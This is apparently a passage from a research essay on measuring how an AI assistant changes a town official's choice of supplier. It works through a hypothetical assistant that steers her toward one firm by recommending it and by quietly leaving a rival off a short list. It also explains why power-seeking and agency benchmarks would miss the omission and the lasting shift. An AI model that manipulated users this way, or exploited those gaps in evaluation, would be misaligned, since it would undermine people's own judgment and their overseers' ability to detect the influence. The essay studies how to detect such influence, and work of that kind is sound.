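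Dahl's measure depends on the baseline. If the baseline is what the official would choose today without the assistant, the measure is 0.55 − 0.55 = 0, because the assistant is already silent. If the baseline is her original choices, it is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. The 0.45 is the change over the six months, but attributing all of it to the assistant assumes that nothing else would have changed her mind. For example, B might have cut its prices in March. A comparison with similar officials who never had the assistant would show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

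*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting such changes by comparing how a person's preferences change with how they would have changed under a reference policy. It sets one limit on the total influence over a period and another on the change in a single step. Both would be needed here. If B's probability rose evenly over the six months, it rose by 7.5 percentage points a month, and a monthly limit of ten points would not have stopped the assistant.

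Where the table gives two figures for the recommendation, the first treats deferring as the official's own choice and the second does not.

| | Before the assistant | It recommends B | It lists only B and D | Six months later, no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Probability of B | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Dahl's measure for B, effect of today's advice | – | 0.45 | no advice to test | 0 |
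| Dahl's measure for B, against original choices | – | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2 or 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| POWER | 0.80 | 0.80 or 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| How often she can guarantee the supplier she wants | always | always or half the time | always for B and D, never for A and C | always |
| Test that would flag the assistant | – | giving and withholding advice at random | putting missing suppliers back at random | comparing her choices with her original ones and with those of officials who never had it |

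### Which tests would flag the assistant

SysAdmin, which tests AI administrators for power-seeking, would probably not flag the assistant in any of the three versions. Azarm and colleagues look for conduct that goes beyond the task, but the assistant only reads the list of suppliers and writes to the official, as its task requires. Leaving A off a form is an omission. If the town had told the assistant to list every eligible supplier, a check of whether it had followed instructions would catch the omission, but would treat it as poor work rather than power-seeking.

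The recommendation is the easiest to detect. An evaluator can give it in randomly chosen months, withhold it in the others, and compare how often B wins. HumanAgencyBench's test of whether assistants leave important decisions to people might also give the recommendation a low score if the judge rated the contract as important enough. Neither test would detect the problem with the short list. To find it, the evaluator has to compare the form with the town's register of suppliers, then restore A in randomly chosen months and see whether the official picks it.

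The lasting change is the hardest to detect because the assistant is no longer doing anything. An analysis of single conversations, like that of Sharma and colleagues, might find one polite recommendation in each of the first six months and nothing to examine in the seventh. To detect the change, someone would need a record of the official's choices from before the assistant arrived, or a comparison with similar officials.

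### If B really is better

Now suppose that B delivers on time more often than A, and that the official has learned this over the six months. She still chooses B with a probability of 0.55, and every figure in the last column of the table stays the same. But most people would say that the assistant had helped her, whereas they would be uneasy if she had merely got used to seeing B's name at the top of the page.

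Observing her choices isn't enough to distinguish the two. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about AI systems that learn people's moral preferences from their choices. To separate legitimate changes in those preferences from changes the system should ignore, developers need to know how the changes came about, which requires data on people's reasons.

If the delivery records show that B is no more punctual than A, the official can't have learned that it is. But even if B is more punctual, she may still be choosing it out of habit, without having looked at the records. Her opinion of the assistant isn't enough to tell either. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared a neutral AI agent with manipulative ones, and recorded people's ratings of the best and the harmful options before and after they talked to an agent. In one set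 of decisions, the ratings shifted for the worse among 59.6% of people who talked to one of the manipulative agents, compared with 28.3% of those who talked to the neutral one. Yet participants rated the agents themselves similarly.

A better test is to change the facts and see whether her choices change too. The evaluator could prepare practice files that swap B's and C's delivery records. If the official has learned to value punctuality, she should now favour C, but if she has only grown used to B, she will keep choosing B. The result would be less clear if she knew something about B that the files leave out, such as how its drivers treat the kitchen staff, so the evaluator should also ask for her reasons and check them.

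Testing other officials would show whether B's merits mattered. Suppose the assistant recommends B to one randomly chosen group for six months and C, which has a poor record, to another. If both groups are equally loyal to their recommended suppliers after the advice stops, the recommendation was enough by itself to create the loyalty. If loyalty to B lasts while loyalty to C fades, B's performance probably contributed. Recommending C to real towns would cause late deliveries, so it would be better to run this trial with simulated contracts.

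A third group could receive the delivery records without any assistant. If its members came to choose B with a probability of 0.40, the records alone would account for 30 of the 45 percentage points. The other 15 might come from the assistant explaining the records well, which is still teaching, or from repetition. The official could have both learned something true and been steered.

The order of events matters too. Dahl held that one party has power over another only if it acts before the other responds. He imagined a company president whose subordinates always obey his new policies. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had suggested every one. The assistant may likewise have recommended B because it had read the official's notes praising B's first delivery. If so, she had begun to change her mind before the assistant said anything, and some of the 0.45 reflects her influence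 on it.

All this evidence concerns what she believes about the suppliers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preferences that change because a person has learned something from those that change through drift or a deliberate decision and are no better informed than before. Suppose the official always knew that B was more punctual, but used to choose A because it employed local people. If she now cares more about punctuality than local jobs, the evaluator cannot tell from the delivery records whether the change is an improvement. They could still find out whether the assistant argued openly for punctuality or just stopped mentioning where each firm's workers lived.
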